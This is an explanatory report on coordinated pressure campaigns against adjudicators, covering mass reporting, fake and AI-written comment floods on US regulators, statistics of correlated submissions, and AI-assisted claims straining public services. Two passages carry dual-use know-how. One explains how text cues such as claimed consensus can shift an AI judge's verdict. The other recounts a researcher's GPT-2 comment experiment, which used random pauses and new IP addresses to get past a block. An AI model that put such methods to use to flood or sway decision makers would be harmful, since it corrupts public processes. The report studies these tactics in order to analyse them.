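# Coordinated pressure campaigns against human and AI adjudicators

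## What adjudicators do and how pressure reaches them

An adjudicator is a person, panel or AI system that must decide a contested matter by rules and evidence. Human adjudicators include judges, arbitrators, football referees, moderators who rule on complaints about social media posts, and officials who decide benefit claims. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do some of this work too. A model that gives a verdict or score on a case, a text or another model's output is called an AI judge. Developers often combine the votes of several AI judges in a panel, as an appeal court does with human judges.

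A pressure campaign is an organized effort to sway an adjudicator's decision through numbers, repetition, hostility or influence, regardless of the merits. The participants may be real people with a sound grievance, but it is still a pressure campaign because the organizers would push just as hard if the grievance were baseless.

### Reasons on a record

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller distinguished adjudication from voting by how the affected person takes part. Voters are guaranteed little more than that their ballots will count; they may argue with their neighbours, but nobody has to listen. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) wrote that a party to a case is guaranteed the chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone whose job includes considering them. Fuller noted that we condemn a judge who sleeps through counsel's argument far more harshly than a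 voter who dozes off in front of the television. Because parties can take part only through argument, the decision must at least claim to be rational or the proceeding becomes a farce, whereas a majority can win a vote simply because it is the majority.

The record is the evidence and argument on which a decision may lawfully or properly rest. Fuller tied adjudication closely to the record, and excluded livestock judges and baseball umpires because no institution promises the contestants a hearing. *Judging Under Public Pressure* (Cohen et al., 2021) uses "judging" more broadly, for any determination that an independent decision maker makes between parties with competing interests, including those made by jurors, fact-finding commissions and referees. The broader definition is better for studying pressure, because a referee also has to apply rules and get facts right, and crowd noise is irrelevant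 to both.

A US federal agency that wants to issue a regulation normally publishes a draft, accepts comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days, and then decides. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency may not base its final rule on how many more comments support it than oppose it, and must reason from the rulemaking record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters.

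Even so, the agency must also consider what people want. In *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Nina Mendelson points out that the governing statute invites "data, views, or arguments" and that many rules turn on values, such as how much nearby accessible bathrooms matter to the dignity of wheelchair users. Many rules are also what Fuller called polycentric, meaning that each part of the answer changes all the others, as a rise in the price of aluminium changes the right price for thirty kinds of steel. Fuller thought such problems poorly suited to adjudication, though he saw this as a matter of degree. A regulator's work is therefore partly legislative. This report still counts regulators as adjudicators because, in the last step of their work, they must give reasons, answer the major criticisms and not decide by the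 number of comments on each side. A mass comment campaign, in which one organizer prompts many people to send similar comments on a proposed rule, can help with that step by supplying reasons, or can try to get round it through the volume of comments.

### One case and four ways in

Suppose an activist accuses a local official of corruption in a social media post, and the official's supporters want the post removed. They start by filing several hundred complaints in an afternoon. The first route of pressure is therefore on capacity, because the complaints take up time that moderators owe to other cases. This doesn't require AI. Robert Dow, an analyst at the US Forest Service, recalled in Grist's *The public comment process is where bureaucracy and democracy get a room* that postcards and letters about one rule on roadless forests rose to nearly a million, and that staff had piles of form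 letters from 22 organizations around them.

AI makes such a pile easier to produce. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a public service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. They separate volume from complexity because the remedies differ. A cap on requests per person limits volume, but it does little about a complaint that used to run to one page and now runs to fifteen. Many services normally operate close to capacity, so a modest surge is enough to create a backlog that delays everyone in the queue.

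Next the platform sorts the complaints, usually with software. If the software hides any post that draws more than a set number of complaints, the supporters can get a post hidden before anyone reads it. Brigading is when a group descends together on a target to vote, reply or report. Mass reporting is when the group uses the platform's complaint tool to try to get content or an account removed. The group is trying to cause a false alarm, in which a harmless item is judged to break the rules. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that sent Facebook hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against people who had criticized the government.

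Public law also has triggers, and some are harder to abuse. When a US agency expects no controversy, it may publish a "direct final rule", which takes effect on a stated date unless substantive adverse comments arrive. If they do, the agency must withdraw the rule, as the Office of the Federal Register explains, and may then start again with an ordinary proposal. The trigger depends on the substance of an objection, so copies of a substantive letter have no added effect. Withdrawing the rule also does not decide whether the objection was right. A system that removes a post once it receives a set number of complaints lacks both protections.

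If the post survives sorting, a moderator reads it, and pressure can now affect the moderator's judgment. The moderator may see the number of complaints beside the post, or may have spent the morning reading abuse. Cohen and her colleagues reasoned that a crowd should sway a referee most when nobody can prove the call wrong, because a debatable decision does less damage to the referee's reputation, and they found support for this in German football data. Whether a post is harassment is a similarly debatable call. An AI judge has no reputation to protect and hasn't spent the morning reading abuse, but cues in the text it receives can still change its verdict, such as a statement that most other reviewers have already condemned the post. A shift toward an answer because others are said to hold it is called the bandwagon effect.

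When the losing side appeals, the case goes back into a queue, which gives a campaign a second chance to exploit adjudicators' limited capacity. The appeal also reaches more senior people, whose jobs may depend on someone else's goodwill, so a campaign can apply pressure through those jobs. Cohen's plainest examples are elected state judges in the United States who expect to run again, and judges who hope for promotion and expect popular rulings to help. A campaign can sway such adjudicators with a credible prospect of losing office, a threat or a bribe, without persuading them of anything about the disputed post.

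### Authentic, coordinated, right

Arguments about campaigns tend to conflate three questions that have to be answered separately: whether a real person is behind the submission, whether somebody organized it, and whether the facts and the rules support what it asks for.

The charity No Kid Hungry, for example, campaigns against child hunger in the United States. Its guide *How to Comment on Federal Regulations* (2023) coaches supporters through the federal comment process and explains that agencies do not finalize rules by majority. The people who follow the guide are real and their comments are coordinated. Whether they are right depends on what each of them reports. A school cook who explains why children miss breakfast under the current rules may be telling the agency something it did not know. Borrowed wording does not change this. Mendelson notes that companies spend heavily on professional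 drafting, and nobody discards their comments because of it.

A chatbot can draft a complaint for someone who cannot afford a professional. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints about banks and lenders and forwards them to the companies. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) looked for AI-assisted writing in 687,241 of these complaints, filed between January 2022 and August 2024. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) reviews observational and experimental work by Sang and Bae, which indicates that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT and that the language of these complaints is measurably different. A customer whose bank charged the same fee twice has a good claim even if a chatbot wrote the letter. Such complaints are authentic and uncoordinated, but enough of them at once can overwhelm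 an office, so agentic flooding can happen without a pressure campaign.

By contrast, the Vietnamese network made false complaints. It relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, according to Gleicher, so a filter for fake identities would have missed much of it. Meta's *Security threats* treats fake accounts as central to "coordinated inauthentic behavior" but does not mention them in its definitions of brigading and mass reporting, so those two categories can cover a network like this one.

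People can also be sincere, unprompted and mistaken. When the US Department of Transportation considered letting drivers switch off their airbags, individuals wrote in with largely unfounded fears about how dangerous airbags were. The department took the letters seriously but did not grant the writers' request. Mendelson reports that it ran focus groups and chose a public information campaign over widespread deactivation.

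Astroturfing makes an organized campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. In Free Press' *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, campaign groups pointed to a secret effort, backed by broadband industry money, that flooded the Federal Communications Commission with millions of paid-for comments against its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The groups wanted agencies to stop treating genuine mass comments as that kind of fraud. An agency should disregard a forged comment as evidence that anyone holds the view in it, but should not throw out a correct calculation that the comment contains.

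Telling coordination from coincidence is difficult. IFTAS's *Brigading*, guidance from a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, advises them to look for signs of organization and of an intent to overwhelm or harass, and warns against mistaking a harsh but spontaneous pile-on for a brigade. Adjudicators must also judge separately whether the complaints have merit. AdNews' *Ad Standards complaints jump 26%* lists Australia's most complained-about advertisements, including a Kia commercial that drew 86 complaints and broke the advertising rules, and a Dettol one that drew 70 and did not. In New Zealand, four complaints about different scenes in one car dealer's commercial were enough for a partial success, according to ASA's *The TV Ads That Pushed New Zealanders' Buttons In 2025*. These few examples cannot show how closely complaint counts and rulings are related in general, but they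 do show regulators considering more than the count.

### How much a large number tells an adjudicator

There is a statistical reason to look past it. Suppose that every submission is a noisy estimate of the same unknown quantity, say the cost of a proposed rule to a small shop, and that each estimate has an error with variance s². The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of s²/n, so more submissions mean a better answer. Now let the errors of every pair of submissions have the same correlation r. The variance of the average becomes s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to s²/m, the variance for m independent estimates, and solving for m gives the effective number of submissions:

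m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the number of independent submissions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to a panel of nine AI judges and found that they carried about as much information as two independent judges. Comment campaigns involve far more submissions, and the loss is greater. The table shows the results for 20,000 submissions, roughly the size of a campaign at California's South Coast air district, and for 40,000.

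| Correlation between errors (r) | Worth of 20,000 submissions | Worth of 40,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 952 | 976 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the errors in any two letters have a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, 20,000 letters carry as much information as about 100 independent ones. Another 20,000 add the equivalent of a quarter of one independent letter. As letters accumulate, the independent part of their errors averages out but the shared part remains, so the total can't exceed the equivalent of 1/r independent letters, where r is the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low".

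Agreement alone does not show that people's errors are correlated. If a hundred residents write letters about black smoke they each saw from the same chimney, they agree because the smoke was there. If they instead rely on the same fact sheet, they share whatever mistakes it contains, even if a chatbot words each letter differently, so varied wording is weak evidence of independent knowledge.

The formula also assumes that every pair of submissions is equally correlated, but in real dockets the correlation varies. If a docket holds 19,900 copies of one letter and 100 letters from people with separate knowledge, a plain average over all 20,000 carries about as much information as one submission, because the copies outweigh the rest. An official who groups the copies and reads one of them has 101 independent letters to work with. A low effective number therefore shows that plain averaging loses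 information, much of which careful reading can recover.

An adjudicator seldom knows r. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies decisions in which each source is well understood alone but the correlation between them is unknown. It proves that, with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, a strategy with the best guaranteed payoff under the worst possible correlation uses a single source and ignores all the others. That standard is very cautious, and anyone who knows something about where the letters came from can do better. Still, the result gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advice about the thousand form letters a stronger basis than official habit.

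The number of distinct issues raised can also matter more than the number of letters. Jeff Ruch of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an American group that supports government whistleblowers, explains in PEER's *Public Comments How to Make Yours Count* that under environmental review law, an agency must respond to all five issues raised in a single letter but has only one issue to answer if a hundred letters raise the same one.

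All of this applies to questions whose answer the submitters are trying to estimate. Sometimes the number of people is itself the fact at issue. If an agency needs to know how many wheelchair users cannot reach a bathroom at work, each authentic report from a different person adds one to the total, even if a charity asked them all to write. The total is a minimum, since most people never write. It also can't show what share of the public is on either side, because the people who write are self-selected. Mendelson adds that a large volume of comments can alert an agency to a view it had overlooked, a pocket of resistance, or a widespread misunderstanding it should correct.

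It is harder to tell from a count how strongly people feel. Someone who gives up an evening to describe an injury shows more concern than someone who clicks to send a ready-made letter. But effort was never an exact measure of feeling, and it is even less reliable when software can produce a long personal letter with as little effort as a click.

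## Comment floods aimed at regulators

US federal agencies have taken public comments under the same basic procedure since Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946. *Tax Regulations* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, explains that an agency must consider all the relevant matter that comments present but doesn't have to change the rule in response to each one. Comments are meant to inform the agency. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, quotes a 1941 report that helped lay the foundation for the Act. In it, the Attorney General's Committee on Administrative Procedure argued that an agency's knowledge is "rarely complete" and that the agency must learn the conflicting views of the people its rules will affect.

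Marcum and Paine (2026), who used to read and answer comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act does not require an agency to consider how many comments it receives. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the same position after several campaigns had written to it. In a reply quoted in *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord's study of lobbying campaigns, the bureau said that a rough tally of comments for and against might indicate how interested the public is, but that it had to decide on the facts and the law in the whole record.

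An agency has to sort through a million letters even if they all make the same point, because it cannot tell that they are copies without checking.

### The net neutrality docket of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. Almost 22 million comments arrived before the deadline and another three million after it, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the Administrative Law Review. Only about six percent were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket within the same second. Weiss notes that at least ten comments used the name Elvis Presley.

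Some campaigns disguised copied comments by swapping synonyms. In a sentence from one campaign of 1.3 million comments, Weiss identifies eight parts and shows three interchangeable phrases for each, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. The disguise is weak because anyone who spots the template can find all the versions, as researchers did after the docket closed.

In 2021, after an investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Her office traced 8.5 million of them to a campaign by Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups that wanted the repeal. The coalition spent $4.2 million on outside companies to simulate grassroots support, according to an accountants' society newsletter, NYSSCPA's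 *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents a comment. Many of the comments used people's names without their consent.

Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported for the Associated Press that the marketing companies involved paid $4.4 million in penalties. The broadband companies and their lobbying firm paid no penalties. James's report, as quoted by Law&Crime, expressed serious concerns about their conduct but did not find that they had broken New York law.

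The other large block of fakes was 9.3 million comments supporting net neutrality, filed under false identities. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, so those comments are evidence of only one person's opinion. Industry money funded only the fake comments opposing net neutrality.

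The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. The commission had proposed the repeal before any of the fake comments arrived, so they do not explain its position. Genuine comments do not seem to have influenced it either. Weiss cites estimates that more than 99% of the comments that were probably unique and authentic opposed the repeal.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concludes that such submissions were not a crisis for rulemaking, and reports no evidence of widespread harm to the substance of rules. The research included interviews with agency staff in the summer and autumn of 2020, when nearly all the known floods consisted of copies and simple templates. The conclusion is sound for that kind of flood, but it gives less reassurance about comments that differ in wording and read as if a person wrote them.

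### Machine-written comments in Idaho

Weiss had already tried that in 2019. Idaho was asking for federal permission to add work requirements to its Medicaid program, public health insurance for people with low incomes, and the federal Medicaid agency had opened a website for comments. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states, after replacing their place names with Idaho ones. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant.

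Weiss used a script on an ordinary laptop to submit the comments over four days, with random pauses to imitate a person. After 897 comments, the website stopped accepting connections from the laptop's address. He sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and was not blocked again. By the end, 1,001 of the 1,810 comments in the docket, or 55.3%, were his. He then withdrew them and gave the agency a list so it could set them aside.

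Weiss tested whether people could detect the machine-written comments. He screened online workers with six easy examples, and the 108 who classified at least five correctly each judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 machine-written and 50 other comments. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. The test had two limitations: agency staff might have done better, and Weiss had discarded roughly half of the machine-written comments he read because they were incoherent or off topic. The second limitation matters less now because the output of current models needs far less filtering.

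The content of the comments matters more than their number. Many argued that the plan would cause people to lose their coverage or burden them with paperwork, and Weiss notes that these arguments resembled those courts had relied on when they blocked similar plans in three states. One comment claimed to come from a social worker with more than 35 years of experience. Officials can judge the paperwork argument without knowing who wrote it, but the social worker's experience is evidence only if the social worker exists. A single invented witness could therefore mislead even an official who rightly ignores the number of comments.

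### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and much of greater Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have set rising sales targets for zero-emission furnaces and water heaters, with fees starting at $100 for gas furnaces and $50 for gas water heaters. District staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that they would prevent almost 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected them 7 to 5.

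Before the vote, the district received tens of thousands of emails opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times later obtained public records showing that more than 20,000 had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Government Technology ran the newspaper's report under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which overstates the evidence. CiviClick offers AI help with writing custom letters, but it is unclear how this campaign used AI, and the district did not reach a definite conclusion on whether AI had written the emails.

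The volume of emails made district staff suspicious, since they usually receive only a handful of comments on an agenda item. They looked for patterns in the emails' language and metadata, then asked roughly 175 of the senders whether the messages were theirs, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five people who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they had not.

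CiviClick did not answer the newspaper's questions, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had told the trade publication Campaigns & Elections that the emails resulted from "aggressive omni-channel outreach" to more than half a million people in the region. By those figures, about one person in 25 sent a message, and the campaign would not have needed to invent anyone. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said that CiviClick had made it easy for constituents to tell board members about the rules' high cost, but he did not say who had paid for the campaign.

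The five replies don't establish what share of the emails were fake. Even if they were a random sample of all the senders, three denials out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for that share. The sample was not random, because people chose whether to reply, and about 170 others did not. If all of those had sent their emails, under 2% of the 175 were fake; if none had, almost 99% were. Their silence is hard to interpret because an invented person cannot reply, and a real one who clicked a button and forgot about it may well ignore a letter from an air district.

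The denials still matter because, if those three people told the truth, someone used their names without permission, which is wrong whatever the overall share. But the denials do not show that AI was responsible, since a careless or dishonest recruiter can add a name to a list without it.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. Evan George of UCLA's law school, who watched the meeting online, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One board member, Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda, said that some constituents were ready to run him out of town.

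But the board was under pressure from several sides. The local US attorney had warned that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting, online or in the room, worried about the cost of new appliances. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have been decisive, whether it came from the emails or the threatened lawsuit. A convincing case that the emails decided the vote would need more direct evidence, such as a member who had favoured the rules and changed position when the emails came in.

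Similar complaints have arisen elsewhere. A Sierra Club press release, published by CleanTechnica as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, cites San Francisco Chronicle reporting on emails to Bay Area air regulators. The newspaper confirmed that at least ten were sent through another platform, Speak4, in the names of people who had not consented. The Sierra Club wanted the Southern California rules to pass and has an interest in discrediting the opposition, but the newspaper checked the ten cases itself. In Ohio, officials have received apparently fake comments against renewable energy and in favour of fossil fuels. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) says regulators there have done little to stop them.

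### How much arrives, and how much only appears to

Marcum and Paine measured long-run growth in commenting using 19.77 million comments from 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov, the website that more than 200 federal agencies use. Agencies published about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of dockets attract enormous responses, and such dockets have become more common. The total number of dockets does not explain the rise.

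The early figures are probably too low, because agencies moved to the site gradually, and the millions of comments sent to the FCC are missing because it runs its own system. Even so, comments have clearly increased. AI cannot be the main cause of at least the earlier growth, because organized email and one-click forms had already produced a sixfold increase by the 2008–2015 period, before chatbots could write comments.

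Most rules attract few comments. GAO randomly selected ten proposed tax regulations and found that one had received 11,050 comments, while four had received five or fewer.

Until September 2026, people could also fake a comment flood on regulations.gov without writing the comments. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that anyone who attached a file to a comment could state how many people it represented, and the site added any number up to 999,999 to the docket's public total. Marcum and Haddad tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

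The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4 but left the old totals in place. Marcum and Haddad compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. The two numbers were close for most of the rules. Some of the larger gaps they found, in the sample and elsewhere, show why a gap alone doesn't prove manipulation.

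| Docket | Received | Posted | What is known about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's own test |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | No innocent explanation found |
| White House budget office, federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Press reported about 500,000 comments |
| Environmental Protection Agency, protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | Agency posts one sample letter per campaign |
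| Copyright Office, royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | No innocent explanation found |

The grants docket is the most instructive case. Its count of more than 164,000 comments was already very high, but reporters used half a million as a measure of public interest. An inflated total gives agency staff no extra letters to read or new arguments to answer, so its likely audience is the press and elected officials, who see the total and seldom open the docket.

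Real comments create work for regulators, and GAO's audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives some idea of how much. Two proposals stood out, one on digital asset transactions such as cryptocurrency sales, with 44,821 comments, and one on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, with 29,989. Interest groups supplied templates for the hydrogen comments. Some people who commented on digital assets said they had used AI, and others complained that AI-written "spam" would make it harder for the agency to hear them.

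IRS officials told the auditors that AI gives each person's comment different wording even when the point is the same. They said that they must consider and address every unique comment, whether or not AI generated it. Because a reworded comment looks unique until someone has read it and recognized the argument, a campaign that uses AI takes more work to process than one that sends photocopied letters, which are easy to set aside.

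The IRS already had a program, bought to manage documents for lawsuits, that GAO found useful for identifying duplicate comments in the digital asset docket. Officials had used it on only about five proposed rules, partly because uploading the comments takes time. The IRS had no way to identify AI-written comments and no policy on them or on mass campaigns, and the Treasury rejected GAO's recommendation to write one.

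GAO warns that the agency risks being unprepared. The Treasury and IRS officials said that the two floods had not substantially altered their timetables and that they had enough staff to handle them. On this evidence, tens of thousands of comments caused extra work but no serious delay. However, officials have some reason to present their own work as under control, and a larger flood or a smaller staff could lead to a different result.

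### Whether volume changes rules

The best data on what mass comment campaigns achieve come from research by the political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues on how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled them. *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, an early summary of the work by Balla's colleague Prasad, compares 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organizations on 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. The median campaign had 408 submissions, but a few very large ones raised the average to 10,487.

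The researchers searched the EPA's written responses to comments. They then listed what each comment asked for on five dimensions, such as who the rule would cover and when it would take effect, and checked these requests against the final rule.

| Measure | Mass campaigns | Company and group comments |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged the comment | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references to it | 3 | 14 |
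| Requests consistent with the changes made | 26% | 42% |

The EPA acknowledged campaigns as reliably as other comments but engaged with them less, and its final rules matched their requests less often. This is partly because campaign comments were short. They averaged 223 words, while one consumer group's comment on a power plant rule ran to 16 pages of data and recommendations. The published version of the study covers 1,049 campaigns on 22 rules. It attributes the pattern to the law, which requires an agency to consider "relevant matter", because campaign letters generally contain little of it.

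The gap between 26% and 42% is an imperfect measure of the effect of comment volume, because the two groups wanted different things. Campaigns by environmental groups mostly asked for stricter rules, whereas companies tended to ask for lighter requirements or later deadlines, and a later deadline may be easier to grant. A match also doesn't show that the comment caused the change. Substantive requests often fail even without a campaign. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when someone only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when someone wanted a different policy.

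Judge-Lord's more basic objection is that the EPA study makes the wrong comparison. When the Sierra Club wants to influence a rule, its lawyers write a long technical comment and its digital team collects form letters. The form letters are meant to add political weight to the lawyers' requests, so comparing the two only confirms that the lawyers write better comments. A more useful comparison would be between technical comments backed by a campaign and technical comments without one.

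Across two dozen agencies, Judge-Lord grouped organizations that lobbied together into coalitions and scored each coalition's success from −2, when the rule moved in the opposite direction, to 2, when the agency met most of the coalition's requests. A coalition counted as having run a campaign if it mobilized at least 100 form letters. The statistical models cover 228 coalitions and adjust for the agency, the president, the coalition's size, whether it supported the proposed rule and whether anyone opposed it.

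Campaigns were not associated with greater success. Among coalitions without a business majority, those that ran a campaign scored about 0.67 points lower than those that did not. A hundred thousand supporters seem unlikely to harm a cause, and Judge-Lord suggests that groups may decide whether to mobilize based on how well they expect to do. If they mobilize supporters when they are already losing, campaigns will look useless or harmful in the data even if they help a little.

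Two of his examples illustrate the average result. Fifteen environmental groups mobilized about 944,000 comments supporting a 2015 rule that defined which waters the Clean Water Act protects, and got some of the changes they wanted. A smaller environmental coalition that ran no campaign on an air pollution rule a few years earlier received the same score.

The method could miss some effects. An agency that expects a campaign may soften its proposal before publishing it, and comparing the proposed and final rules would not reveal that. Campaigns may also win delays, which the scoring treats as less important than changes to the text. Judge-Lord also chose a sample weighted towards rules with many comments, so the results apply more to contentious rules than to ordinary ones. Within those limits, his study and the EPA study both found that comment volume has little visible direct effect on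 what federal agencies decide.

Comment campaigns are more likely to have an indirect effect, through Congress. Judge-Lord found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when advocacy groups had mobilized the public, and that coalitions with more legislators behind them did better. But legislators side disproportionately with coalitions led by business, even though public interest groups run most of the campaigns.

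The IRS received 44,821 comments on its digital asset rule and finalized the rule in 2024. In 2025 Congress passed a resolution cancelling it, and the president signed the resolution. The comments may have contributed nothing to that outcome, but opponents who had lost at the agency could still win in Congress, which had no duty to base its decision on the docket.

### Career staff and political boards

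The South Coast board is more like Congress in this respect than like the EPA's staff. The career officials who sort comments at a federal agency don't depend on the senders for their jobs, and they must answer the arguments in writing, which a court may later examine. The South Coast board consists of elected officials and appointees, the campaign wrote to them directly, and Rodriguez was plainly thinking about his constituents when he explained his vote. The board rejected rules that district staff had recommended.

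That contrast fits the idea that volume affects politicians more than career staff, but the evidence is lopsided because it compares hundreds of campaigns with a single disputed vote. Political appointment alone also doesn't make a body responsive to volume. The FCC's five commissioners are political appointees too, and the largest docket in the agency's history did not change the commission's position.

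Elected board members may also properly ask how many constituents object, because whether households should pay more for a furnace in return for cleaner air is partly a question of values. Each forged name makes the count of objections less accurate.

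## Surges of AI-written complaints and appeals

A regulator can answer a thousand copies of a comment in one paragraph, but a tribunal or complaints office normally has to decide each person's claim separately. Someone has to work out what the claim asks for, hear the other side and give a result. A claim that fails can take as long to decide as one that succeeds, so when claims become easier to write and more are filed, adjudicators have more work.

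### Effort as a filter

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in a February lecture that the availability and cost of lawyers used to limit the number of claims. He said courts should expect many more now that AI can create them for free (quoted in Tomlinson and Meers, 2026, *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*).

In a simple model, lowering the cost of filing brings in strong claims for small sums as well as weak claims. Suppose that people file when pV > c, where p is their chance of winning, V is the amount at stake and c is the cost of filing, including the value of their time. If filing costs £200, someone with £500 at stake will file only if their chance of winning is above 40%. If a chatbot cuts the cost to £10, the threshold drops to 2%, and many weak claims become worth filing. Someone with a 90% chance of recovering £150 has an expected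 gain of £135, so they would also file at £10 but not at £200.

Schmitz and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain agentic flooding. They accept that individuals rarely calculate like this, but argue that the model often describes whole populations well. Long before chatbots could write, demand rose when filing became easier. For instance, after Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose 33%.

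Effort was never a fair test of a complaint's merit, because a letter that takes a lawyer ten minutes can mean a week of worry for someone who is ill or reads poorly. In *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*, Rose (2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to win a claim against the energy supplier SSE, which had tried to charge him for a defunct electricity meter.

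A writer's effort also served as a signal to the reader. The best measurements of how AI changes this come from hiring. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short contracts, workers bid for jobs with a price and a short cover letter. In April 2023, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a one-click tool that wrote a letter to match the job description. Employers could not see who had used it.

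Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed 5.8 million bids from the eight months around the launch. They measured how closely the keywords in each letter matched those in the job post, and compared workers with and without access to the tool. Using the tool raised the match by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored gained the most, so the letters became harder to tell apart.

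Employers responded within a month. The correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52%, and the drop was larger among employers with recent hiring experience. The correlation also fell for letters written without the site's tool, although some of those writers may have used ChatGPT instead. Employers relied more on workers' past records, and the correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score rose by 22%.

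The weaker correlation suggests that employers came to trust tailored letters less. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models spread, workers on the same site who sent more tailored proposals had spent more time on them and were more likely to complete the job. After the models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion. In the paper's simulation of a market where letters carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the tool arrived, so the actual harm may have been smaller, at least in the first few months.

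Losing this signal should hurt adjudicators less than employers, because adjudicators have to examine the merits anyway and should never have decided a claim on its polish. The problem arises earlier, when staff need a quick way to tell which claims deserve attention first. Relying on reputation instead, as employers do, would also be a poor solution for a tribunal, because it would favour law firms and regular complainants over a person filing a first claim.

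### What public services report

Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax to public consultations, for evidence that AI was already straining governments. They used an AI model with web search to list 2,288 services that might be affected. To enter the dataset, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to produce, evidence of a matching change in demand, and a statement by the government or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. One of the researchers checked each case and decided whether to include it. The final dataset had 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions, under 4% of the candidates.

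Government officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources, such as news outlets and professional publications, did so in the other 26. Requests became more complex in 76 cases, and in 42 of those they also became more numerous. In the remaining eight cases, they only became more numerous. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had both problems. They largely attributed a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

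The share of complex cases may be high partly because officials can often recognize chatbot prose in a long letter but not in a form with short fields. In 87% of the cases, people had used a language model to write the text with little effort, and almost all of them did the rest by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of AI agents filing claims through government websites by themselves.

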